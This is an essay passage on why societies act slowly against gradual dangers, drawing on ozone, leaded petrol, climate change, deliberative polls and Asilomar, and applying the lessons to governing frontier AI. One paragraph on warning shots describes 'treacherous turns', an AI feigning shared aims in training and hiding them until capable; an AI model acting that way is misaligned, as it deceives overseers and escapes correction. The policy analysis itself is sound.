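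Before a society acts on a slowly growing danger, somebody has to measure it, experts have to agree on what the measurements mean, the public or its officials have to pay attention, and someone with authority has to decide. These steps can happen out of order, and any of them can take decades.

### What causes the delays

Measurement is slow partly because the data are noisy. The Antarctic ozone hole is a region of very thin ozone that opens every southern spring. In 2025 it was the fifth smallest since 1992, and a year later it was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, according to the American government figures in The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). The weather over Antarctica caused the jump, but anyone who looked only at those two years would think the ozone layer was collapsing. The 2026 hole covered 10.5 million square miles. Paul Newman,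 who led NASA's ozone research for many years, estimated that it could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger with the pollution levels of 2000. By that estimate, about 25 years of progress had shrunk the hole by about 9 to 16%, a change that the weather can easily hide.

People also forget what normal looked like. Robert Kehoe, a toxicologist whose laboratory was funded by the makers of leaded petrol, found lead in factory workers who did not handle it and concluded that such amounts were natural and fairly harmless. Critics objected that everyone in the plant was breathing the fumes. Kehoe then tested farmers in a remote village outside Mexico City and found lead in them too, though he also found it in their food and utensils. Needleman and Gee explain in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* that these "natural" levels became the core of his argument. Independent scientists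 did not show until the 1960s and 1970s that people carried hundreds of times more lead than before the industrial revolution. One of them was the geochemist Clair Patterson, whom Needleman (1998) presents as Kehoe's great opponent in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*. AI users could lose their baseline in a similar way, because each new system is only somewhat more capable than one they are used to.

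Experts can take a long time to agree even when everyone is honest. According to the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*, some scientists want very strong evidence before they accept that an exposure causes harm. Experts can also agree on something false. In the Japanese town of Minamata, where a chemical factory was poisoning the fish with mercury, doctors at first missed the damage to unborn children because the medical consensus was that the poison could not cross the placenta.

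Companies can make this worse by paying people to cast doubt on evidence of harm, as tobacco firms did. American producers of beryllium, a metal used in nuclear weapons, hired public relations firms and consultants to dispute evidence that workers were getting lung disease at legal levels of exposure. When the evidence became too strong to deny, the industry found a new reason to delay a stricter limit. A company can profit from each year of delay even if it eventually loses the scientific argument.

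Public attention is scarce, and a slow danger rarely produces news on any particular day. In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle", in which the public discovers a problem with alarm, realises how much a solution would cost and gradually loses interest as another problem takes its place. Governments sometimes suppress warnings. In 1936 the US Federal Trade Commission called leaded petrol entirely safe and ordered rival fuel sellers to stop criticising it.

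Someone then has to decide whether to act. The people whom action would burden usually know it, while those who would benefit may be children or not yet born. Officials may also never have settled what evidence would be enough. David Ozonoff, an environmental health researcher, studied American water pipes that leaked a toxic solvent into drinking water, which nobody noticed until 1976. Information about the solvent's dangers was available before the pipes were laid. Ozonoff concluded that the science "has not been hidden" but had failed to guide action, possibly because nobody was clear about what evidence would trigger it.

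### Ozone from 1974 to 1987

In 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists in California, warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) threatened the ozone layer. CFCs hardly react with anything, so manufacturers used them in spray cans, refrigerators and foams. Molina and Rowland reasoned that this stability would let the gases drift up intact into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. They had not observed any damage to the ozone layer, but many Americans stopped buying spray cans anyway, and the United States banned most aerosol uses of CFCs in 1978.

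In May 1985, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third. A NASA satellite had recorded similarly low values, but the software had flagged them as probable errors. Most models had predicted a slow, mild thinning, so the loss surprised nearly everyone.

Governments were already negotiating by then. In March 1985 they had signed a convention in Vienna that committed them to little beyond research and cooperation but gave them a forum. On 16 September 1987 they adopted the Montreal Protocol, which required them to cut the main CFCs by about half by the end of the century. Scientists were still flying instruments through the Antarctic stratosphere that month to find out whether chlorine was responsible. The negotiators acted on a good theory and an alarming observation, before experts had fully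 settled the cause. The results of the flights then convinced most remaining doubters, and later amendments turned the cuts into a near-complete phase-out.

Every country has ratified the Montreal Protocol, and the ozone layer is recovering. Ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000 and have since fallen by about a third relative to their level before the ozone hole, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The 2022 scientific assessment projected that, if policies stay in place, the ozone layer will return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over the Antarctic. In 2009 the UN credited action on CFCs with preventing an estimated 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts, figures repeated by the environmental health network CHE (2013).

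Several conditions made ozone depletion easier to address than most environmental problems. A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, began supporting international limits in 1986. DuPont and its rivals could develop and sell substitutes. From 1990, richer countries paid into a fund that helped poorer ones switch. The harm was also easy to explain, since voters could picture getting skin cancer.

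Governments have to keep measuring after they act. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. That kind of detection may become harder. According to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026), the WMO has warned that the world is losing its ability to track the ozone layer's recovery.

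### A century of leaded petrol

Thomas Midgley, the chemist who invented CFCs, had earlier put lead into petrol. In the early 1920s, while working for General Motors, he found that tetraethyl lead stopped the company's new engines from "knocking", a problem caused by fuel igniting too soon. In 1922 a chemist warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would hang low over busy streets. The Surgeon General asked the company whether it had considered public health. Midgley replied that it had done so very seriously, "although no actual experimental data has been taken", and that the average street would probably be free of detectable lead.

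After workers died making the additive, the Surgeon General called a conference in May 1925. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, predicted that the poisoning would develop so slowly that leaded petrol would be nearly universal "before the public and the government awakens to the situation". Emery Hayhurst, a state health official and paid consultant to the manufacturer, answered that 27 months of public use would have revealed any harm. The conference lasted less than seven hours, and the manufacturer suspended sales while a committee of scientists investigated.

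That committee studied 252 people for seven months and found no good grounds for a ban. It also warned that longer exposure might cause chronic disease and said that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse". The early response had been quick. Within three years of the first warning, the American government had held a public hearing and the manufacturer had suspended sales. But the Public Health Service never did the follow-up work, and for the next 40 years, as Needleman and Gee recount, the additive's manufacturer and General Motors conducted and funded all the studies of it.

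A substitute was available here too. In 1921 Midgley drove to an engineers' meeting on a fuel blend containing 30% alcohol and praised how cleanly it burned, but by 1925 he and his boss were denying that any alternative existed. Alcohol was probably much less profitable for General Motors and its partners, which included DuPont. Any distiller could have supplied it, whereas six decades later DuPont could expect to earn money from whatever replaced CFCs. A substitute therefore helps most when the companies that must give up a product can profit from its replacement.

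Frontier AI has few producers, as CFCs did, and Aguirre argues in effect that it also has a substitute, since weaker AI can deliver nearly all the benefits. But the leading companies seem to expect much larger profits from stronger AI, so they have little reason to settle for weaker AI unless their rivals must do the same.

The United States began to remove lead from petrol in the 1970s, partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters that carmakers were fitting to reduce other pollution. Children's blood lead levels then fell quickly. Most rich countries had banned leaded petrol by the 1980s, but 117 countries still used it in 2002, when the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) and its partners began a campaign of technical help, publicity and investment in refineries. Sub-Saharan Africa stopped using it within four years, and Algeria became the last country to switch in July 2021. UNEP's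 *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) puts the annual gains at more than 1.2 million premature deaths avoided and $2.45 trillion for the world economy. ECR's *Leaded petrol runs out of gas, century after first warnings* notes that the dollar figure comes from a single 2010 study, so it is best treated as a rough guide. Sub-Saharan Africa's quick progress supports the version of the premise in which societies respond well if they get help.

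### When agreement on the science is not enough

Climate change is a harder case for optimists, because scientists measured the problem and largely agreed on it decades ago. In 1979 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5°C, a range that still contains the best current estimates. Governments set up an international scientific panel in 1988 and signed a framework treaty in 1992. Yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60% higher than in 1990.

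Most of the delay was in deciding to act. Fossil fuels supply about four-fifths of the world's energy, thousands of companies and many governments depend on selling them, and for a long time there was no cheap replacement. Helping poorer countries switch would also take far more money than the ozone fund needed. Oil companies paid to spread doubt about the science, as the lead industry had, but another Montreal Protocol seems unlikely even if they had been honest, since voters who accept the science still object to expensive fuel.

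The response to climate change has partly succeeded after more than 40 years. Solar panels and batteries have become far cheaper, partly because governments subsidised them early, and current policies now point to a little under 3°C of warming by 2100, compared with about 3.5°C or more a decade ago. Partial success is very valuable against a danger that worsens gradually, but it would be much less valuable against an AI system that nobody could switch off.

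In *Architecture Without an Architect*, a review essay on the global governance of AI, Chesterman (2026) sees climate change as a stark warning. Countries still struggle to act on it, even though it moves slowly and the scientific consensus is fairly clear. AI moves fast, and there is no consensus about it and even less willingness to coordinate. He is right about the pace and the disagreement. However, the number of companies that governments would have to restrain is much closer to the number in the CFC case than in the climate case. Economies also do not yet depend on frontier AI as they depend on oil, though this advantage will shrink as more businesses build their work around frontier AI.

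### How many alarms are false?

These histories could mislead if most warnings turn out to be wrong and people remember only the ones that came true. The European Environment Agency, an EU body, has published two collections of case studies on what followed early warnings. The first, in 2001, had 14 cases, including asbestos and CFCs. The second, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), added leaded petrol, Minamata, beryllium, tobacco smoke and others. Most are false negatives, cases where warnings existed but nobody took preventive action. In the historical health cases, the agency found that there was more than enough evidence to act much earlier and that businesses were slow or obstructive.

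The 2001 editors looked for false positives, in which governments took precautions that proved unnecessary, but found none strong enough to include, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*. For the 2013 volume, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner searched more thoroughly. They collected 88 cases that people had called false positives and judged only four to be genuine:

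- the American mass vaccination of 1976 against a swine flu epidemic that never came
- the belief that the sweetener saccharin causes cancer in people
- American reluctance to allow the irradiation of food
- fears about a disease of maize

They classed most of the others as real risks, open questions, alarms that never led to regulation, or cases where reducing one risk increased another.

The study is good evidence that critics of regulation often cite bad examples, but much weaker evidence of how likely a new warning is to be true. Hansen and Tickner counted a case only if a government had acted, so their count left out false alarms that governments ignored. Suppose there are 200 warnings, of which 50 are true. Regulators act on 20, and 16 of those are true. A historian would then find four unnecessary precautions and 34 neglected dangers, and might conclude that governments should listen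 to warnings far more often, even though three-quarters of the warnings were false.

The classification also depends on judgement. According to a commentary published by the business group Cambridge Network, the open questions included mobile phones, power lines and the MMR vaccine. Large studies had already found no link between that vaccine and autism. The agency itself warned in 2007, 2009 and 2011 that mobile phones might cause head cancers, but a 2024 review commissioned by the World Health Organization found no link with brain cancer. Phones now look like a false alarm, so the true number of false alarms is probably higher than four. Successful precautions cause the opposite error, in which people mistake a real danger for a false alarm because the disaster they prevented never happened.

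In the case studies, societies facing real dangers repeatedly had the information they needed years before they used it. Mistaken precautions can also do harm, as when the 1976 vaccination campaign led to some deaths. The cases don't establish how probable an AI catastrophe is.

### Would a warning shot be enough?

Many people who expect governments to be slow hope for a warning shot, meaning a harmful but survivable event that shows a larger danger is real. An AI system might cause a disaster that frightens the public and makes strict rules politically possible very quickly. Carlsmith's expectation that political will could change a great deal relies partly on such evidence.

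History gives the idea some support. Chesterman argues that major change in global institutions requires a crisis, and notes that the League of Nations followed the First World War and the United Nations the Second. The sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly outside the United States. The scandal rescued a bill that Senator Estes Kefauver had been working on for years, and in 1962 Congress passed a much stricter drug law.

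But some crises changed little, and a list of institutions that followed crises leaves them out. In October 1924 a worker at a leaded petrol laboratory in New Jersey began to hallucinate and died within days. Four colleagues soon died, and another 35 had severe neurological symptoms. Newspapers printed pictures of men in straitjackets, and New York banned the fuel. This was nearly as strong a warning as a campaigner could want. Managers blamed the workers for carelessness and said that the public, who would breathe much smaller amounts, had nothing to fear. The day after the fifth death, a government bureau published animal tests, which General Motors had paid for, that appeared to show the fuel was safe. The fuel was back on sale within two years.

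Minamata is even more discouraging, because the victims were members of the public. Officials identified the disease in 1956 and attributed it to waste from the factory. The Japanese government put industrial growth first, and the factory kept using the process until 1968.

Disasters seem to change policy when the cause is hard to dispute, a remedy is ready and the industry cannot separate the accident from its ordinary business. An AI disaster might meet none of these conditions. If an AI system damaged a power grid, its developer could blame a misconfigured test, a criminal user or an ordinary bug, and might be partly right. The developer could then fix that problem and keep building more powerful systems. Governments might even wrongly conclude that they need such a powerful technology before their rivals get it. The bombing of Hiroshima showed how terrible nuclear weapons were, and the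 Soviet Union responded by speeding up its own programme.

A warning shot may also never come. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes "treacherous turns", in which an AI system appears to share its makers' aims during training and reveals different priorities once it is capable enough. Such a system would have a reason to avoid small, visible disasters. Less capable or more careless systems might still cause some first, which is a large part of why a slow takeoff looks safer. But years of mostly harmless AI could persuade people that the early warnings were alarmist.

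Even a well-understood warning is useful only if there is enough time left to act on it. Governments agreed on a treaty within two years of the discovery of the ozone hole, which was remarkably fast. On the estimate of algorithmic progress that Carlsmith cites, the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance would fall to an eighth in that time. A limit on computing power that was strict enough when negotiations began could be far too loose when they ended. The European Environment Agency's *In conclusion* gives similar grounds for concern, though as a broad judgement rather than a measurement. It describes the world since 2001 as faster at adopting technology but slower at making policy on complex problems.

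Acting earlier is also difficult, for a reason Chesterman takes from the technology scholar David Collingridge. A technology is easy to control while its risks are uncertain, but much harder to control by the time they are clear. The ozone negotiators partly avoided this dilemma by making a weak agreement before they had strong evidence, then tightening it as the evidence improved. Governments could do something similar with AI by agreeing in advance which test results or incidents would trigger a halt, drafting the rules they would then need, and paying for monitoring independent of the companies being monitored.

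## Reasoning calmly about risk in public

A government that wants to halt AI development will have to explain why to voters, and many writers doubt that this can go well. Some think frightened people panic, and others think most people know too little about policy, or are too partisan, to weigh a complicated risk. If they are right, it might be safer to leave decisions about advanced AI to a few officials, scientists or company executives.

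### The case against crowds and voters

The worry about crowds owes much to Le Bon's *The Crowd*, a French bestseller of 1895. Le Bon claimed that people in a crowd acquire a kind of collective mind, lose their critical judgement and catch feelings from each other almost as if hypnotised. He concluded that a crowd always reasons worse than a person alone, though it may behave better or worse. He thought that people in crowds readily sacrifice their own interests to the group, which would help with a collective action problem. But he also thought that crowds can't want anything for long, and a policy on AI may have to last for years.

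Le Bon's account of crowds is hard to use as an argument for letting experts decide. He counted juries and parliaments as crowds, and he wrote that distinguished specialists from different fields decide general questions little better than "a gathering of imbeciles" would. His evidence was mostly anecdotes, many from the French Revolution.

In *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, the economist Bryan Caplan argues that voters are worse than ignorant, because they confidently believe falsehoods about economics. In his view, they underestimate the benefits of markets and of dealing with foreigners, judge prosperity by jobs instead of output, and expect conditions to get worse. They have little reason to correct these beliefs, since one vote almost never changes an election's result.

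If Caplan is right, voters may restrain AI too much. People who distrust markets and fear for their jobs would probably support limits on AI even if it were safe. Caplan compared voters' answers with economists' in a 1996 survey, but *Voter rationality and democratic government* (2008) objects that the biases disappear if one asks whether voters support harmful policies at all, since by that standard voters favour free trade.

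The political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels argue in *Democracy for Realists* (2016) that most people vote with their party or social group and adopt opinions to match. They also argue that voters punish leaders for events beyond anyone's control. In their most famous example, shark attacks on the New Jersey shore in 1916 lost President Woodrow Wilson votes in beach towns. Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall later examined fatal shark attacks across more than a century of American elections and found little sign that they affected voting. The claim about party loyalty has much better support and is more troubling for AI policy, because if one party adopted AI safety as its cause, many of the other party's supporters might dismiss the evidence.

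The philosopher Jason Brennan goes furthest, arguing in *The Right to a Competent Electorate* that only people who show enough competence should vote. He imagines jurors who ignore the trial, or convict a defendant because they believe a conspiracy theory or dislike his religion. Brennan thinks the defendant would have no duty to accept their verdict. Governments also force their decisions on people and can ruin lives, so he thinks citizens have a right to competent voters. He expects restricting the vote to produce better policy, but admits that nobody knows for sure.

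In *Against democracy* (2016), Brennan argues that taking part in politics and deliberating about it tend to make people more irrational, biased and mean. He sorts citizens into apathetic "hobbits", biased "hooligans" and scientifically minded "vulcans". Brookings' *Rise of the Libertarian technocrats*, a review of the book, notes that nearly all the research he relies on is about the United States.

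None of these writers shows that a few people should decide about grave risks. Caplan's *The Myth of the Rational Voter* recommends markets as the main alternative to majority rule, and Brennan's competent electorate might still contain millions of people. Anyone who would leave AI to a few people must also believe that those few would reason better under the pressures they face. Brennan's principle covers officials as well as voters, and he defends it partly by arguing that it is wrong to expose people to undue risk. By that standard, an executive who races to build a system he considers dangerous seems at least as much at fault as a careless voter.

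### How often people panic

Sociologists have looked for panic in disasters since the 1950s and found very little. Some writers use "panic" to mean extreme, groundless fear, and others to mean headlong flight in which people drop ordinary norms, as when parents abandon their children. In *The Sociology of Panic*, Quarantelli (2001) reviewed the research and concluded that panic is rare, usually involves a handful of people and ends quickly.

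Journalists seem to have invented much of the evidence for mass panic. In 1938 an American radio play presented a Martian invasion as news. Only about 12% of the audience believed it even slightly, and the stories people still tell of listeners fleeing their homes came mainly from sensational press reports. A Swedish station later broadcast a fictional news programme about a nuclear accident, and within an hour other media were reporting widespread panic. A survey of the audience found that fewer than 10% had believed the programme, fewer than 1% had reacted in any way, and nobody had fled.

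Most people also behave fairly well when the danger is real. Clarke (2002), in *panic*, describes a 1977 fire at a Kentucky nightclub that killed 165 people. About 1,200 were in the main room when staff told them to leave, and most queued calmly. Some screamed, pushed or jumped over tables once smoke and fire came in, but they did not attack each other to get out. Clarke thinks more of them would have lived if they had felt urgency sooner, which suggests that complacency was a greater danger in this fire than panic.

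On 7 July 2005, bombers killed 52 people on three London underground trains and a bus. John Drury, a social psychologist, was travelling that morning to present his research on emergency evacuations, as he recalls in *20 years since the London bombings* (2025). He and his colleagues later collected dozens of accounts from the trains. They found that survivors often helped one another and seldom behaved selfishly, although many thought they might die and most were strangers. Their explanation was that the shared danger led people to see themselves as one group. Being part of a group seems to have helped these passengers cope, contrary to Le Bon's view that it weakens people's judgement.

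Survivors may leave their own selfishness out of their accounts. Clarke also concedes that nobody has surveyed disasters fully enough to produce statistics on panic. But Quarantelli, whose research centre had done nearly 700 field studies, told him he would struggle to cite more than a few marginal cases of panic.

### Officials who fear panic

In *Elites and Panic*, Clarke and Chess (2008) suggest that people in power may fear panic, cause it or panic themselves. They draw partly on their research into the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States, and describe their argument as "evocative, not definitive". Clarke's earlier article gives an example. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the utility's representatives did not tell the public, or even government officials, how serious the accident was, because they wanted to limit panic.

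According to a note added in 2005 to *Fear of Fear* (2003), a column by the risk communication consultants Peter Sandman and Jody Lanard, officials and experts who knew that the 2004 Asian tsunami might be coming decided not to warn the public because they thought a warning might cause panic. That decision can explain only part of the death toll, since the Indian Ocean had no tsunami warning system and many coastal villages would have been hard to reach in time. British officials had a related worry in 2020 that people would soon tire of pandemic restrictions.

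False reassurance also makes the next announcement harder to believe. Clarke describes how the US Army said that no chemicals could escape while it destroyed old weapons. Mustard gas and sarin then escaped, and many people stopped trusting the Army's promises. An AI company that hides a dangerous test result to avoid alarm could lose trust in the same way, and would deprive governments of evidence they need. It might have good reason to withhold details such as instructions for making a pathogen, but it can announce that a system has a dangerous ability without explaining how to use it.

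The disaster studies are weaker evidence about how people respond to slow or abstract dangers. *Common Misconceptions about Disasters* says that panic usually requires people to see an immediate threat of entrapment, with escape routes closing, no other way to survive and nobody to help. A debate about AI doesn't create those conditions, and people are more likely to get bored, deny the problem or follow their party. The guests in the Kentucky nightclub also knew what to do once they saw the smoke, whereas people who worry about AI disagree about whether there is a danger and how to escape it. Clarke accepts that societies sometimes overreact for years to supposed threats such as witches or drugs, in what scholars call moral panics.

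Quarantelli also leaves financial panics aside, though they may be the closest comparison. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day. Each had good reason to withdraw before the others did, and together they brought down the bank. AI developers who race because they expect their rivals to race are in a similar position, and staying calm would not solve their problem.

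### Giving voters time and information

Organisers can test whether ignorance makes the public unfit to judge by briefing people and seeing how they judge afterwards. James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford University, developed the deliberative poll to do this. Pollsters question a random sample and invite its members to a meeting. Participants receive briefing papers checked by advisers from opposing sides. They talk in small groups, where a trained moderator tries to stop anyone from dominating, and question experts who disagree with each other. They don't have to reach agreement, and at the end they privately answer the original questions again.

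In September 2019 Fishkin and his colleagues held "America in One Room", which brought 523 registered voters to a hotel near Dallas for a long weekend to discuss immigration, health care, the economy, the environment and foreign policy. The organisers also surveyed a comparison group of more than 800 people who stayed at home. Among Republicans, support for making undocumented immigrants leave before they could apply to live in the country legally fell from 79% to 40%. Among Democrats, support for giving every newborn a government bond fell from 62% to 21%. Participants from the two parties moved closer together on most of the questions that had sharply divided them, and came to dislike each other less. A year later, participants were more engaged in politics than the comparison group.

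This looks like strong evidence against Brennan's claim that deliberation makes people worse, but some evidence supports him. In 2005, Reid Hastie, David Schkade and Cass Sunstein gathered small groups from Boulder, a liberal city in Colorado, and from Colorado Springs, a conservative one, to discuss subjects that included a climate treaty. After talking among themselves, the liberals were more liberal and the conservatives more conservative. The discussions had no balanced briefing, no opposing experts and few people with opposing politics. Deliberation seems able to calm people or inflame them, depending on who takes part and how the organisers run it. Most public argument about AI, especially online, is probably closer to the Colorado discussions.

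Many of the Dallas participants moved towards the centre, which is pleasant in a divided country but doesn't show that they got nearer to the truth. If the risk from AI is very high, the best policy may sound extreme, and a process that rewards moderation could miss it. Fishkin's team did test deliberation about a slow danger in 2021, when nearly 1,000 Americans discussed climate and energy online. Participants, Republicans as well as Democrats, became more willing to act on climate change. This is closer to the AI case, although the participants could learn about a kind of scientific consensus that doesn't yet exist for AI.

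### Assemblies and the people who run them

A citizens' assembly usually lasts longer than a deliberative poll and ends with recommendations. Organisers send out thousands of invitations, then draw lots among the volunteers so that the members match the population in age, sex, region and education. This can't fully correct for self-selection, because people who give up several weekends to discuss policy are unusual.

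Governments have treated the results differently. Ireland asked 99 citizens to consider abortion in 2016 and 2017, and most of them recommended a much more liberal law than politicians had expected. In a 2018 referendum, 66% of voters supported removing the constitutional ban. In France, President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate convention "without filter", but his government weakened or dropped many of them. The members rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10 on average. The Irish assembly probably had more influence partly because a referendum let voters decide, whereas the French proposals went to ministers and members of parliament, whom industry could lobby.

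Several citizen panels have deliberated about AI. In November 2023, 11 randomly chosen members of the British public followed the events around the government's AI Safety Summit. They asked for a global governing body for AI and a larger role for citizens in British policy. Early in 2024, Belgium convened 60 residents for three weekends to discuss how the European Union should handle AI. These panels give a better idea than ordinary opinion polls of what people would think after learning about AI, but 11 people are far too few to represent a country.

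The organisers' choice of question matters even more than the number of people. In 2023 Meta worked with Stanford on a forum that asked about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States how chatbots should give advice and interact with people. Those are reasonable questions, but answering them doesn't settle whether anyone should build superintelligence. The briefing matters too. An assembly whose briefing treats extinction as science fiction will probably reach different conclusions from one whose briefing opens with the risk of extinction. The best available safeguard is probably to let people on opposing sides approve both the question and the briefing.

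Good moderators are expensive, which limits how many people can deliberate. In the essay *On Becoming Human*, Zubizarreta-Ada (2025), who has studied human facilitators, describes one of their basic techniques, which is to repeat back what someone said and ask whether they heard it correctly. She thinks AI could support this work, though she is more interested in the attitudes facilitators bring to it.

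Google DeepMind tested a related idea in the "Habermas Machine", named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about the conditions for fair public argument. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues described it in *Science* in October 2024. Each member of a small group privately wrote an opinion on a political question. A language model drafted several statements that the group might accept, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system used these predictions to simulate an election and showed the group the top-ranked statements. The members criticised the winner, and the system revised it.

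More than 5,700 people in Britain took part across the experiments. They preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and group members tended to agree more with each other afterwards. Results were similar in an online assembly that roughly matched the British population. The successful statements took account of minority objections and did not simply restate the majority view.

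However, the human mediators were ordinary participants with a financial incentive to write well, so the experiment doesn't show that the system can match a professional mediator. The members also never talked to each other directly, and the system did not check their facts, so a group could agree on something false. A debate about AI would raise another difficulty, because an AI company would be supplying the mediator.

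These experiments support the version of the premise in which societies can reason well if helped. That help requires money, skilled staff and organisers whom both sides trust, and it has so far reached only a tiny share of voters.

### Scientists who stopped before any harm

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that could cause tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues were alarmed, and he put off the experiment. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that would insert DNA from animal viruses. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

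In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, with lawyers and journalists present. They argued fiercely. James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, had signed the letter but now wanted to end the moratorium. On the last evening, lawyers warned the scientists that they could be liable if someone got hurt. The next day nearly all of them backed a plan that let most of the work resume, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. Some work would require weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, and the most dangerous experiments would have to wait. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued rules for the researchers it funded in 1976, then relaxed them over the following years as the feared harms did not appear.

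Asilomar was a meeting of experts who left ethics and biological weapons largely off the agenda, and critics accused them of trying to avoid outside regulation. The public soon got involved. When Harvard planned a new laboratory in 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, suspended the riskier research and appointed a board of residents to study it, including a structural engineer, a nun and the owner of a heating-oil business. After months of hearing scientists on both sides, the board recommended allowing the research with some extra safeguards. Its members handled a technical and entirely hypothetical risk without panicking or simply deferring to Harvard, which is better than pessimists would have predicted. But this was only one board, in a city with an unusual number of scientists to consult.

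In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* about mirror bacteria, which nobody can yet make. Many of the molecules of life can exist in two mirror-image forms, and all known organisms build their proteins and DNA from the same versions. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite ones. The scientists warned that immune systems might fail to recognise it and that the viruses that normally attack bacteria could not infect it. If it could also find enough food, it might spread widely and kill people, animals and plants. They thought creating one would take at least a decade, and recommended that nobody try unless strong evidence showed it to be safe. One of them, Kate Adamala, had been working towards mirror cells but gave up the project.

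The scientists did not ask for an end to research on individual mirror molecules, which could be used to make long-lasting drugs. Researchers still disagree about the steps between those molecules and mirror bacteria, such as building a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins. A mirror ribosome would be useful for producing drugs, but it would also bring researchers closer to being able to make mirror bacteria.

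Restraint required little sacrifice from either group. In 1974 recombinant DNA had produced no commercial products, and Genentech, the first company to build a major business on it, was founded in 1976. The general moratorium lasted about seven months, and researchers expected to go back to work under safer conditions. The NIH paid for much of the American research and could withdraw its grants. In the break-even formula given earlier, the yearly cost *c* was tiny, so even slight trust in the process would have justified the pause. Scientists are giving up even less with mirror bacteria, because no product depends on them and mirror molecules offer most of the likely medical benefits.

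Neither case included a serious rival who badly wanted to go ahead. Soviet scientists attended Asilomar, but the Soviet Union went on to use genetic engineering in its secret weapons programme. Asilomar therefore shows that experts can reason carefully about a danger before anyone is hurt, and that academics will keep to an agreement that requires them to give up little, but not that states will do the same when they see a military advantage.

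AI researchers have tried to follow the biologists' example. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a conference at Asilomar, which produced 23 principles for AI. One was that development teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, signed the principles, but they included no request to postpone work. For the biologists of 1974, pausing mostly meant publishing some papers later, while an AI company that pauses alone today could lose customers, staff and investors to its rivals within months.

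## Caring about strangers and future people

Self-interest can stand in for compassion when an AI might kill its own makers, but a selfish person would also consider what safe superintelligence could offer. Bostrom works through a simple case in his 2026 paper. An average person alive today can expect about 40 more years. If superintelligence cured ageing and kept everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, people could expect about 1,400 more. Let *x* be the probability that launching it kills everyone at once. Launching then raises life expectancy if

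$$(1 - x) \times 1400 > 40$$

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the same calculation would still favour launching at any risk below a third.

Bostrom notes that few people would toss a coin to decide between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. But someone who is old, ill or unusually bold might accept a similar gamble on superintelligence, and the head of the company that wins the race to build it could also expect wealth and power. Self-interest therefore restrains people much less when they expect a great deal from superintelligence, as many of the people building it do.

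Compassion matters most when the people who make a sacrifice are not the ones it protects. If an American company delays a model, its investors lose money, while most of the people the delay makes safer live abroad or have not been born. Psychological pessimism is the view that human minds are too short-sighted, partial or excitable to deal with large, slow dangers. Much of the evidence for it is about how little people feel for distant strangers.

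### Numb to large numbers

The psychologist Paul Slovic uses the term "psychic numbing" for people's tendency to feel little more, and sometimes less, as the number of victims grows. In an experiment that Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Slovic published in 2007, participants earned $5 for filling in questionnaires and could then give some of it to Save the Children. Some read about Rokia, a hungry seven-year-old girl in Mali, and gave $2.38 on average. Others read statistics about millions of hungry Africans and gave $1.14. A third group read both and gave $1.43. Learning that millions of others were in the same position seems to have made people less generous to Rokia.

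This result may not be reliable. In 2023 Maximilian Maier and colleagues ran a similar experiment with about 1,000 people and found no difference in donations between one named victim and many unnamed ones. The donations were imaginary, so this was not an exact repeat of the original, but the team also found signs that journals had been more likely to publish studies that showed the effect.

An older experiment is closer to the decisions governments make. In 1997 David Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues asked people how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when a disease threatened 15,000 people and 100,000 when it threatened 290,000. People seem to have judged the grant by the share of those at risk it would save, and so gave each life less weight when the disease threatened more people.

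If this is how people think, telling them that AI threatens eight billion lives, or trillions of future ones, will add little to their concern. But officials do not have to rely on their feelings. American regulators value each life saved by a safety rule at roughly $13 million, whether the rule would save ten people or ten thousand. Slovic wants laws and institutions that make governments act on mass suffering even when nobody's feelings match its scale.

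### Is human morality too near-sighted?

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu make a broader case for pessimism in *Unfit for the Future* (2012). They begin by arguing that humans evolved to care mainly about their relatives, neighbours and the near future, because for most of their history they lived in small groups with simple tools. In their view, humans also came to feel much guiltier about harm they cause than about harm they allow, and less responsible for a harm when many others contribute to it.

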